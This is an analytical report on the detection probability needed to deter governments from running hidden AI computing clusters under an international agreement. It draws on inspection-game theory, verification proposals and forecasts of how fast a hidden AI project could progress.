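# The detection probability needed to deter hidden AI computing clusters under an international agreement

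## What hidden clusters are and why detection need not be certain

An international agreement to limit AI development would restrict how much computing power its parties use to train AI models. A *hidden cluster* is AI computing hardware that a party uses in breach of the agreement, either at an undeclared site or unreported inside a declared data center. Inspectors cannot promise to find every hidden cluster, so the agreement's designers have to work out how likely detection must be to deter a government from cheating.

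Suppose two rival powers agree to stop training models above a certain size and to put their AI chips under inspection. One government then considers keeping 20,000 chips out of the inventory and training a forbidden model on them. If it finishes undetected, it will have a more capable model than its rival, which kept to the agreement. If the rival finds the cluster in time, the government will lose the chips and the money, the agreement may collapse, and sanctions or worse may follow. The government doesn't need to be certain of getting caught to drop the idea. A one-in-three chance might deter a government that expects a modest gain and a harsh penalty, while one that expects the model to settle the rivalry for good might accept a much higher risk.

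The probability that matters here is the chance that somebody discovers the cluster early enough for others to stop the project or take away its benefit. It excludes discoveries that come too late for either.

Inspectors cannot be certain that no hidden cluster exists, because that would mean proving a negative. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and concluded that nobody can rule out a deliberately concealed facility, even one with tens of thousands of chips. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. Its scenario *AI 2040* describes the United States and China jointly delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) until 2040. The project thinks the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The remaining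 1.5 percent would still be about 300,000 chips, based on the research group Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Those chips would not all belong to one owner, but even a fraction of them would make a large cluster.

### Why agreements would monitor hardware

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing hardware. Data and algorithms are information, which can be copied and carried across a border unnoticed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware as the easiest of the three to put under controls that others can check, because it is physical. AI chips are also expensive and specialized, and frontier development takes thousands of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty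 with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit.

TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Because so few companies are involved, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, have more confidence in tracking chips from the factory onwards than in finding secret data centers later. They also worry about distributed training, in which many separate sites work on one model, because a large project may then not need a large building.

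Limiting hardware is an imperfect way to limit AI capability, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips. A limit that is tight enough in one year may be too loose a few years later. This is partly why Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research as well as chips.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-center chip, so a newer chip that is twice as fast counts as two. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) follows the MIRI draft in assuming that one H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format.

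An H100 chip has a power rating of 700 watts. Parshall estimates that the rest of the server (processors, memory, fans, power conversion) raises the draw to about 1 kilowatt per chip in practice, and cooling raises it to about 1.6 kilowatts. So 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts at the servers and 16 megawatts in all, roughly the consumption of 13,000 American homes. Newer chips do more work per watt. An air-cooled server with Nvidia's B200 chips needs about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, including cooling. The figure of 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents is therefore a little low for older chips and about right for newer ones.

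A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, according to the estimate Koopmanschap and Barten use. At the MIRI draft's 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, the chips would cost a little over $300 million. Ten times as many would cost about $3 billion, which a major government could still afford.

### Undeclared sites and unreported hardware

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the task of ruling out undeclared AI computing in two. Inspectors must account for everything that happens in the data centers they know of, and they must establish that nobody holds other data centers, or large scattered collections of chips, that could be used to violate the agreement.

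In a declared data center the inspectors already have the address. They can count the chips, install cameras, meter the electricity and compare it with the work that the operator reports. If doubts remain, the parties can have the hardware switched off and check that it stays off. All of this depends on the host's cooperation, and on measurements precise enough to expose the unreported part of a very large total. (Chips that inspectors have counted may also run a forbidden job. That is misuse of known hardware, a neighboring problem, which calls for checks on what the chips compute.)

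No one tells inspectors where an undeclared site is, so the search relies on *national technical means*, a Cold War arms control term for monitoring that one state does without another's permission. Examples include satellites and signals intelligence (the interception of communications and other electronic signals). Harack and colleagues call these methods unilateral, as opposed to cooperative methods, in which the inspected state helps show that it is complying. They expect unilateral methods to reveal the broad outlines of a rival's investment in chips and power, but little about what the chips are computing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, recommended in August 2026 that American intelligence agencies track foreign computing much as they track the material for nuclear weapons. It listed satellite and infrared imagery, human sources, intercepted signals and chip supply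 chain records as ways to do this.

The two searches partly overlap. A whistleblower can expose either kind of cluster, and Parshall suggests that measurements from the electricity grid, combined with meters inside a declared data center, could tightly limit how much hardware its operator hides there. But good inspections at declared sites do not make up for a poor search elsewhere, because inspectors who cannot find undeclared sites see only the chips that each government chooses to show them. IFP likewise treats technical verification as workable only where each party is already highly confident that the other has no large unreported data centers.

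### Deterrence, warning and reassurance

Governments would want monitoring for three reasons, which are easy to confuse because the same satellites and inspectors would serve all of them.

Whether a government is deterred from cheating depends on its own estimate of the chance of discovery and on the penalty it expects. A surveillance capability that nobody outside an intelligence agency knows about may catch violators, but it does little to deter them. This is a problem for national technical means, since agencies keep much of what they can do secret. A government may also comply because it overrates its rival's intelligence services.

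Monitoring that fails to deter a government from starting a hidden project can still warn a rival in time to stop it. The value of the warning depends almost entirely on when it comes. If the project needs twelve months and the rival finds it after ten, the rival has two months to act. Discovery in month fourteen may still justify sanctions, but it comes too late to serve as a warning.

Reassurance is for the side that complies. Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules. Without that confidence, there may be no agreement at all. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they suspect that others will not do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. Harack and colleagues compare this situation to a prisoner's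 dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

A chance of detection high enough to deter a rival from building a hidden cluster may still be too low to reassure a government that is complying with the agreement. If a rival would never risk a 50 percent chance of discovery, monitoring at that level deters it. But the complying government sees only that its inspectors have found nothing, and they would have found nothing half the time even if a cluster existed. Unless it has other reasons to think the rival is deterred, it may leave the agreement even though everyone is complying.

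### Agreements as of December 2026

As of December 2026, no treaty both limits AI development and lets its parties check one another's compliance. Researchers and advocates have written drafts and detailed proposals. Besides the MIRI text and the AI Futures Project's plan, the main ones are *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues. When they published the MIRI draft in November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for it did not yet exist.

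So far, governments have only held talks and made voluntary commitments. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi Jinping urged coordination on safety, while Donald Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, EconoTimes, 2026).

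Trump and Xi did reach an understanding about weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that a week later neither government had explained how this would work. The presidents are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

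Twenty-nine other countries have signed a treaty to found a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, as Stan (2026) reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. The treaty would establish an intergovernmental body, which falls short of agreed limits with inspections. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

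Verification technology is also at an early stage. IFP estimates that barely 50 people work on it worldwide, and calls that count optimistic. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) says the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

### What verification studies leave out

Published studies of AI verification mostly examine whether a given method can find a cluster, and seldom how often it must succeed to deter cheating. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at the moment of detection, and list as a limitation that they do not specify what response would deter a violator. Harack and colleagues discuss how certain the verifying state must be, but for only about one page in a main text of about 130.

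Parshall estimates how many site visits per year would give American inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one part of a covert training network within two years. The paper treats the 95 percent target as largely a political choice that should depend on how the evader sees the risk. Its reasoning is that a rational actor cheats only if the detection probability is below the gain from cheating divided by the sum of that gain and the penalty for being caught. Raising the target from 95 to 99 percent takes about 1.4 times as many inspections, and lowering it to 90 percent takes about a fifth fewer. The main text gives no figure for the gain or the penalty, so it does not establish which of these targets would be enough to deter cheating.

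## The detection probability at which cheating stops paying

A government considering a hidden cluster can compare the expected value of cheating with that of complying, which is set to zero here. The *gain*, G, is how much better off than complying the government is if the project succeeds before anyone finds it. The *penalty*, L, is what it loses if others find the project in time and punish the government. The *project cost*, K, is what it spends in either case. The *detection probability*, p, is the chance that others find the project in time.

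With probability 1 − p the project succeeds and brings in G. With probability p it fails and the government loses L. It pays K in both cases, so cheating is worth, on average,

(1 − p)G − pL − K.

The government does no better by cheating than by complying when this amount is zero or negative. Multiplying out gives G − K ≤ p(G + L), and dividing by G + L gives the *required detection probability*:

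p* = (G − K) / (G + L).

Cheating is worthwhile only when the detection probability p is below p*. Parshall's rule for the rational evader uses the formula for p* without K.

Leaving K out often does little harm, because it matters only when it is a large share of the gain. If success is worth $300 billion to a government and the chips cost $3 billion, K lowers p* by one hundredth of its value. Without K, only the ratio of penalty to gain counts:

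- If the penalty equals the gain, p* is 50 percent. The government is betting at even odds, and it stops when it is as likely to lose as to win.
- If the penalty is four times the gain, p* is 20 percent. One discovery wipes out four successes, so the government needs better than four successes per discovery to come out ahead.
- If the penalty is a quarter of the gain, p* is 80 percent, because a single success pays for four discoveries.

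| Penalty relative to gain | p* with no project cost | p* if the project costs a fifth of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1/19 | 95% | 76% |
| 1/4 | 80% | 64% |
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 4 | 20% | 16% |
| 19 | 5% | 4% |

The table also shows what the 95 percent target in Parshall's inspection estimates would achieve. With K at zero, a 95 percent chance of detection is the minimum needed to deter a government whose gain from cheating is nineteen times its penalty, and far more than is needed when the penalty equals the gain.

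### How far a heavy penalty can replace detection

The formula can also be used to find the penalty needed for a given detection probability p. With K again at zero, the penalty must be at least (1 − p)/p times the gain. That is equal to the gain at a 50 percent chance of detection, three times the gain at 25 percent, and nine times at 10 percent. Imperfect detection is enough to deter cheating if the other parties can threaten a loss of that size and the violator expects them to carry out the threat. This may well be true for a government that hopes for a modest commercial lead and depends on foreign trade.

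Penalties are limited, though, by how much a government has to lose, while the gain from cheating may have no comparable limit. The largest chance of escaping detection that still deters cheating is 1 − p*, which equals (L + K)/(G + L). If the penalty is 1 and K is ignored, that chance is about 9 percent for a gain of 10, 1 percent for a gain of 100, and 0.1 percent for a gain of 1,000. As G grows, p* approaches 100 percent, so no fixed penalty makes mediocre monitoring enough to deter a government that expects to win almost everything.

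Another limit comes from speed. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models two states that bargain over many periods. In each period, one of them can spend resources on an attempt to become newly armed, which has a small chance of success. If the attempt fails, the other state notices it with some probability. The deal then ends, and the arming state loses its share of what both sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, which the other state had been giving it as a reward for compliance.

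Suppose each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, and ignore its cost and the discounting of future payoffs. If being newly armed is worth five times the reward, Coe and Vaynman's inequality requires a 44 percent chance of noticing a failed attempt. If it is worth ten times the reward, the requirement is 100 percent. If it is worth more than that, even perfect monitoring does not deter the state, because the attempt may succeed before any report comes in. The simple formula for p* does not show this problem separately. Its p counts only timely discovery, so p cannot reach 100 percent if the project has some chance of finishing before others can act, however good the sensors are.

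Coe and Vaynman's main argument is that raising detection to the level states need is often too dangerous, because inspections open enough to prove compliance may also show the inspecting side where to strike or how weak the inspected military is. They find that most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defense publication, similarly argues that in the case of AI, better analytics would expose more violations but also reveal more secrets from the same data.

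### When the inspector also chooses

So far p has been a fixed number, but it depends on how hard inspectors look, which depends partly on how likely they think cheating is. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a thinking opponent as if it were part of nature. His main example is a driver deciding whether to speed when the police might be near.

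An *inspection game* models this situation as an inspector with limited resources facing a party that may secretly break a rule. In the version below, the government gains 10 if it cheats unnoticed and loses 10 if the inspector finds the cluster. A search always finds a cluster if there is one, but reduces the inspector's payoff by 1. An undiscovered cluster reduces it by 20. Each cell gives the government's payoff, then the inspector's.

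| | Inspector searches | Inspector does not search |
|---|---|---|
| Government cheats | −10, −1 | +10, −20 |
| Government complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No cell of the payoff table is stable. If the inspector always searches, the government complies. But searching a government that always complies wastes money, so the inspector stops, the government cheats, and the inspector starts searching again. In the only equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its two options.

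The government is indifferent between cheating and complying when the inspector searches half the time, because cheating then wins it 10 as often as it loses it 10. The formula for p*, (G − K)/(G + L), gives the same result when G and L are both 10 and K is zero. The inspector is indifferent between searching and not searching when the government cheats 5 percent of the time, because a 5 percent chance of losing 20 is an expected loss of 1, the same as the loss from a search. Some cheating therefore persists, and the amount depends only on the inspector's payoffs.

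If the penalty is four times heavier, the government is indifferent between cheating and complying at a search rate of 20 percent, so the inspector searches less and the cheating rate stays at 5 percent. Tsebelis proves that in games of this type, a heavier penalty lowers the equilibrium rate of enforcement but does not change the equilibrium rate of violation. Cheating falls at first, but the inspector notices and searches less, and cheating returns. Tsebelis concludes that reducing cheating requires changing the inspector's incentives. In the example, halving the cost of a search halves the cheating rate.

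Tsebelis also applies the argument to economic sanctions. If sanctions would hurt the target more than it gains by deviating, making them heavier does not change how often it deviates. If they would hurt it less, it deviates every time. As indirect evidence, he cites a 1978 review of research on crime, which found the data too weak to show whether heavier penalties deter. This support is thin, because the review would probably have found the same thing if penalties had a moderate effect that is hard to measure.

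The theorem also depends on the penalty not affecting the inspector. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes a game in which the inspector collects the fine, so a heavier fine reduces violations by making searches more rewarding. Penalties under an AI agreement would probably have the opposite effect, because sanctions and military strikes hurt the states that carry them out. If punishing the violator lowers the inspector's payoff by 10 in the example above, a discovery leaves the inspector better off by only 10 instead of 20, and the equilibrium cheating rate doubles to 10 percent.

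Searches also miss violations. In the game of Kolokoltsov and colleagues, the probability of a search multiplied by the probability that it catches a violator must equal p*. In the example, where p* is 50 percent, an inspector whose searches succeed 80 percent of the time must search 62.5 percent of the time. If searches succeed only 40 percent of the time, the government cheats even if the inspector always searches.

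This relation helps to explain a result from Wittman (1989), *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, which studies arms control agreements when verification is imperfect and no third party enforces the terms. One of Wittman's "paradoxes of information" is that countries use a verification technology less often the better it is. In the example, when the success rate of a search rises from 80 to 100 percent, cheating falls only from 6.25 to 5 percent, because the inspector uses much of the improvement to search less often, cutting the search rate from 62.5 to 50 percent.

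How far this applies to hidden clusters depends on whether monitoring would slacken. Satellites would keep taking pictures for other reasons, but analysts' time, on-site visits and political willingness to pursue a suspicion could more easily decline after some quiet years. However, if a successful hidden cluster would be a disaster for the inspecting side, the burden of searching is small by comparison, and the equilibrium cheating rate is very low. With damage of 10,000 instead of 20, it would be 0.01 percent.

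### Announcing an inspection rate in advance

Cheating persists in this equilibrium because the inspector cannot promise to keep searching. An older line of research, which began with nuclear arms control, covers the case where the inspector can make that promise.

Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, wrote the first of these models in 1962. As Ferguson and Melolidakis describe it in *On the Inspection Game*, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. The other side may break the rule in one period of its choice, and it sees each inspection as it happens. Michael Maschler generalized the game in 1966 and let the inspector announce its random strategy in advance. The violator can't do the same without revealing that it intends to break a treaty.

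*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides the field's history into three phases. Until about 1968, researchers worked mainly on a nuclear test ban and paid little attention to measurement error. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, they turned to accounting for nuclear material, which brought in statistics. From 1985, they dealt with intrusive agreements on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons, and with the apparent failures of the non-proliferation system in Iraq and North Korea.

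In *Inspection Games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) use the term leadership for an inspector announcing a strategy and binding itself to it. If the inspector in the example above binds itself to searching half the time, the government gets zero on average whether it cheats or complies. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) proves that full compliance is the only consistent outcome of such a game. If the government cheated at exactly this search rate, the inspector could have announced a slightly higher one, at which the government would lose on average by cheating.

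So commitment stops the cheating without any increase in searching, and it also leaves the inspector better off. Without commitment, the inspector in the example loses 1 on average, through searching and missed clusters. With commitment, it loses only 0.5, from searching half the time. A heavier penalty then clearly helps the inspector too. If the penalty rises to 40, searching 20 percent of the time secures full compliance, and the inspector's loss falls to 0.2.

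Tsebelis reaches a different answer for an inspector that moves first. He argues that if the police enforce the law more often than the equilibrium rate, the public stops violating it, and the police then want to cut back. This is true of police who can change their minds, so the disagreement is about whether the inspector can commit to searches that it expects to find nothing.

An agreement could help inspectors commit to a level of inspection by fixing the number of inspections, funding them for years ahead and choosing the sites with a random draw that both sides can check. Maschler used a roulette wheel to illustrate such a draw. Commitment is harder for intelligence agencies, because they do not publish how often they look at a given region, and outsiders could not confirm the figure if they did. It therefore suits on-site inspections better than national technical means, on which the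 search for undeclared sites mostly depends.

Under a fixed yearly quota, a government can cheat safely once the inspections are used up. Suppose an inspector has one inspection a year, the government can cheat in any of the twelve months, and the penalty equals the gain. In von Stengel's solution, the inspector uses the inspection in each of the first eleven months with probability 1/13, and in December with probability 2/13. December gets twice the weight because a government that has seen no inspection by then knows that one is coming, so it complies and forgoes only the gain. A government caught earlier in the year also incurs the penalty. Even if the inspector announces these probabilities and keeps to them, the government complies only until the inspection has taken place, and then cheats. On average it still gets 11/13 of the gain. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set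 an overall inspection frequency and use a public randomizing device to decide when to inspect. The inspector would then never run out of inspections, and the government couldn't use past inspections to predict the next one.

These models fit a short violation, such as one weapons test or one diversion of nuclear material. A hidden cluster has to run for months, which gives the inspector more chances to find it.

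Leadership also seems to match the historical record better than an equilibrium with constant low-level cheating. *Inspector Leadership* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996) points out that inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases, though the record omits undetected violations and so may overstate compliance. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) found that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party still complies when inspections can produce false alarms.

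An inspectorate that monitors several countries has to divide its effort among them. Avenhaus and Canty (2011) study this problem for the Non-Proliferation Treaty in *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources*. Each country has its own p*, so equal effort for all probably isn't the best division. Raising the detection probability from 40 to 60 percent deters a country whose p* is 50 percent, but makes no difference for one whose p* is 20 percent, which was already deterred, or 80 percent, which still isn't.

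### Covert adversaries

Cryptographers have arrived at much the same condition. They traditionally designed protocols either for parties who follow the rules but try to learn others' data, or for malicious parties who may break the rules in any way. Protecting against malicious parties takes a lot of computation. Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell proposed an intermediate case, the *covert adversary*, who will cheat if it can avoid being caught. A protocol for this case only has to expose cheating with some guaranteed probability, which they call the deterrence factor. If that probability is at least p*, a rational party does not cheat.

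At declared AI data centers, a government that wants to look compliant has to avoid detection every time, while one that openly attacks the monitoring equipment can keep trying until something works. If each audit has only a 5 percent chance of exposing a continuing violation, and the audits are independent, twenty audits have a 64 percent chance of exposing it. Inspectors can also combine several mediocre methods, as long as the methods do not all fail for the same reason.

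Auditors who sample jobs at random need to examine relatively few of them. Suppose that 1 percent of the jobs in a data center break the agreement, and that auditors recognize a forbidden job whenever they examine one. Then a random sample of 300 jobs has a 95 percent chance of including at least one forbidden job, whether the center runs a million jobs or a billion. If only 0.1 percent of the jobs are forbidden, the auditors need to sample about 3,000 for the same chance.

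Inspectors can only sample computing jobs at data centers they know about. If a government and its companies work together to build a secret data center, sampling has no chance of exposing the jobs run there. Sampling therefore depends on chip tracking that both sides trust, and establishing such tracking is at least as much a political problem as a technical one.

The model also fits AI less well near the end of a project. In the model, a covert adversary fears exposure at any time, but a government that expects a decisive advantage (a lead so large that others could no longer effectively resist or punish it) needs secrecy only until it has that lead.

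### What the calculation assumes about governments

The analysis so far assumes the violator is a single actor weighing known payoffs. Governments differ from this model in ways that can change p* substantially.

The people who decide on a hidden project may not bear its full consequences. If the penalty is four times the gain, p* is 20 percent for the country as a whole. But a leader who would enjoy the whole gain and suffer only a quarter of the penalty has a personal p* of 50 percent. A security agency that starts a project without telling the foreign ministry may weigh sanctions even less. Officials who would personally go to prison or lose power, on the other hand, can be more cautious than the national interest requires.

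Inspectors also have to guess the payoffs. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger 1991) starts from a model in which both sides know each other's payoffs, then considers uncertainty about the potential violator's payoffs. Weissenberger mentions an earlier approach of maximizing "excess deterrence", which in the terms used here would mean keeping p as far above the best estimate of p* as possible. Setting p at the average of the possible values of p* does not work. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that a rival's p* is 20 percent and a 30 percent chance that it is 80 percent. The average is 38 percent, but a 38 percent chance of detection is no more likely to deter the rival than a 20 percent chance. Inspectors need a detection probability of 80 percent to be confident of deterring this rival.

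The value of complying is also uncertain. The formula sets it at zero, which makes sense if the rival also complies and nobody punishes the innocent. But a government that suspects its rival of running a hidden cluster expects to fall behind if it complies. This makes the gain from cheating larger by comparison and raises p*. False alarms also raise p*, because a government that complies may be punished anyway.

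The p in the formula is the violator's own estimate of the detection probability. Suppose p* is 50 percent. If monitoring would succeed 70 percent of the time but the government believes the figure is 30 percent, it cheats and probably gets caught, which is bad for everyone. Uncertainty about p deters only if it raises the average estimate, because the expected value of cheating changes linearly with p. A government that thinks the chance is equally likely to be 20 or 60 percent should behave exactly like one that is sure it is 40 percent. Governments that have put effort into concealment may also think they are less likely to be caught than a typical violator, and their estimates are the ones that matter.

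US officials in the era of the SALT nuclear talks, which began in 1969, justified looser verification standards partly by assuming that the "mere possibility of detection" deterred the Soviet Union, according to *The Verification Issue*, a critical account from the conservative Heritage Foundation. That amounts to assuming a p* close to zero, which is reasonable only if the penalty is many times the gain.

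An inspecting state can try to raise its rival's estimate of the detection probability by showing what it can detect. But publishing evidence of a violation can also reveal how the state obtained it. Coe and Vaynman point to research on this "disclosure dilemma", in which exposing one violation may make the next one harder to detect.

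## What a hidden AI project could gain, and how soon

The required detection probability p* rises with the gain from cheating, G. Whether a discovery comes in time depends on the *project time*, T, the time the hidden project needs to reach its goal. Nuclear arms control offers little help in estimating either number for AI. A government that secretly builds its first bomb can deter attacks, but its rivals keep their own arsenals and can still punish it. A hidden AI project might bring anything from a small commercial lead to a decisive advantage. Physicists know how much material a bomb needs, so analysts can work out how long a given plant would take to produce it. Nobody has yet built an AI that gives a decisive advantage, so every estimate of how long that would take is a forecast.

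### How AI could speed up the project

Once inspectors control the supply of new chips, a government that has hidden some can't easily add more. To get more capable models from the same hardware, it needs better algorithms and training data. AI systems can do a growing share of the research needed to find these, including coming up with ideas, writing code and running experiments. The government can run as many copies of a good AI researcher as its chips allow. Using AI also means it needs fewer human staff, so fewer people might reveal the project.

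This process could speed itself up, because better algorithms make the AI researchers more capable, and they then find further improvements sooner. Forecasters use the term *software-only singularity* for a runaway version of this process that needs no extra hardware. Whether it can happen depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the simplest models, progress accelerates if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the algorithms, and slows if efficiency less than doubles, even though AI does the research.

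The *Takeoff Forecast* published with AI 2027, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project in 2025, shows how forecasters turn this reasoning into a value for T. It estimates how long each step would take if only humans did the research, then divides by the speed-up from AI. Its central estimate is that humans would take 19 years to get from an AI as good as the best human AI researchers to one that is vastly better. The weaker AI would make research 25 times faster, which cuts the 19 years to nine months. If the speed-up grew steadily to the 250 times that the forecast assumes for the stronger AI, the step would take less than four months.

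The forecasters' 80 percent interval for the 19-year estimate ran from 2.3 to 380 years, or from five weeks to fifteen years at a 25-fold speed-up. For the last step, to superintelligence, the interval ran from 2.4 to 1,000,000 years. The forecasts also assumed a leading company, with far more chips than a hidden project would have.

In a separate 2025 estimate, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research nonprofit, guessed how much software improvements alone would speed up AI progress once AI can do all AI research. They put the chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one year at about 60 percent, and the chance of fitting in more than ten years at about 20 percent. If a hidden project could move at that pace, inspectors might have only months to find it.

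### Why a shortage of chips would slow it

In one branch of *AI 2040*, China runs a hidden project, and the work goes much more slowly. The AI Futures Project said in an online discussion that this branch assumes the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research and development. The hidden project therefore has about one two-hundredth of the computing power used for AI research elsewhere.

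A covert project with 500,000 H100s would still be a very large undertaking. The chips would cost about $16 billion at the MIRI draft's 2025 price and draw about 500 megawatts. The project's size is also uncertain. The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate, before allowing for later detection, is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times what the branch assumes.

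In the scenario, the agreement takes full effect in 2030, when an unrestrained race would have been about a year from superintelligence, but the hidden project doesn't reach superintelligence until about 2044. A reader asked why it needs more than ten years to do one year's work, especially when it can read everyone else's published research. The AI Futures Project replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and that the hidden project has very little of it. Astral Codex Ten likewise reports the authors' estimate that the hidden chips would take "somewhere north of a decade" to produce a decisive advantage.

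A shortage of chips slows research because the project can run fewer AI researchers, has to wait longer for experiments, and cannot train as large a model at the end. Suppose, for example, that a round of research takes ten days, with six days of thinking and coding and a four-day experiment. An AI that thinks and codes instantly cuts the round to four days, which is only 2.5 times faster. If the project has so few chips that the experiment takes forty days, each round takes four times as long as the original ten days, even with the AI's help.

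A hidden project could partly work around this. Researchers can learn a lot from small experiments, and more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. AIs may also be better than human researchers at choosing which experiments to run. How much these things help is probably the most important open question about T, and nobody has measured it for research done entirely by AI.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the answer. The table gives the time a hidden project would need to do the research that the racing companies would have done in a year, assuming that research speed is proportional to some power of computing power. In the middle column, the project has 1/200 of the companies' combined computing power, as in *AI 2040*. The right-hand column compares it with a single leading company that has a fifth of the combined total, which may be fairer because rival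 companies duplicate much of one another's work.

| Research speed is proportional to | With 1/200 of the computing power | With 1/40 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 200 years | 40 years |
| Its square root | 14 years | 6 years |
| Its cube root | 6 years | 3 years |
| Its fifth root | 3 years | 2 years |

The square root happens to give the same 14 years as *AI 2040*, whose model is more detailed. If we use the cube root and take the leading company as the benchmark, the same cluster needs only about three years. In *Plan A*, a list of further research that the scenario calls for, Larsen (2026) writes that the team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

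Chips also wear out. Another participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* believed most AI chips fail after about five years of use, and asked how a hidden project would replace them. If that figure is right and the agreement cuts off the supply of new chips, a 14-year project would lose most of its hardware long before it finished. A government in that position would do better to choose a goal it could reach in a few years.

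### Signs that AI research is already accelerating

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying the AI company Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff, and published its results on November 5, 2026. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR combined the models' scores on many tests into one number. That number rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 since then. METR estimated that the increase had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

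METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the extra speed, but stressed how uncertain this was. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI would be making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also from the AI Futures Project. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

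They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In one of the simple models they consulted, by Davidson, superintelligence arrives in about a year if a software-only singularity occurs.

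The same group has predicted progress that was too fast and, later, too slow. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace their scenario predicted, an estimate they later revised to 75 percent. Their forecasts from the summer of 2026 were too slow, if METR is right about Anthropic.

Data from OpenAI show an even sharper change. OpenAI published the *pretraining loss* of 13 models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any further training. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast.

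AI may not have caused the jump. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research and a stock of underused computing power all at once. That would produce a jump without AI doing any of the research. The jump would also be a one-off, so extrapolating the new slope would greatly underestimate T.

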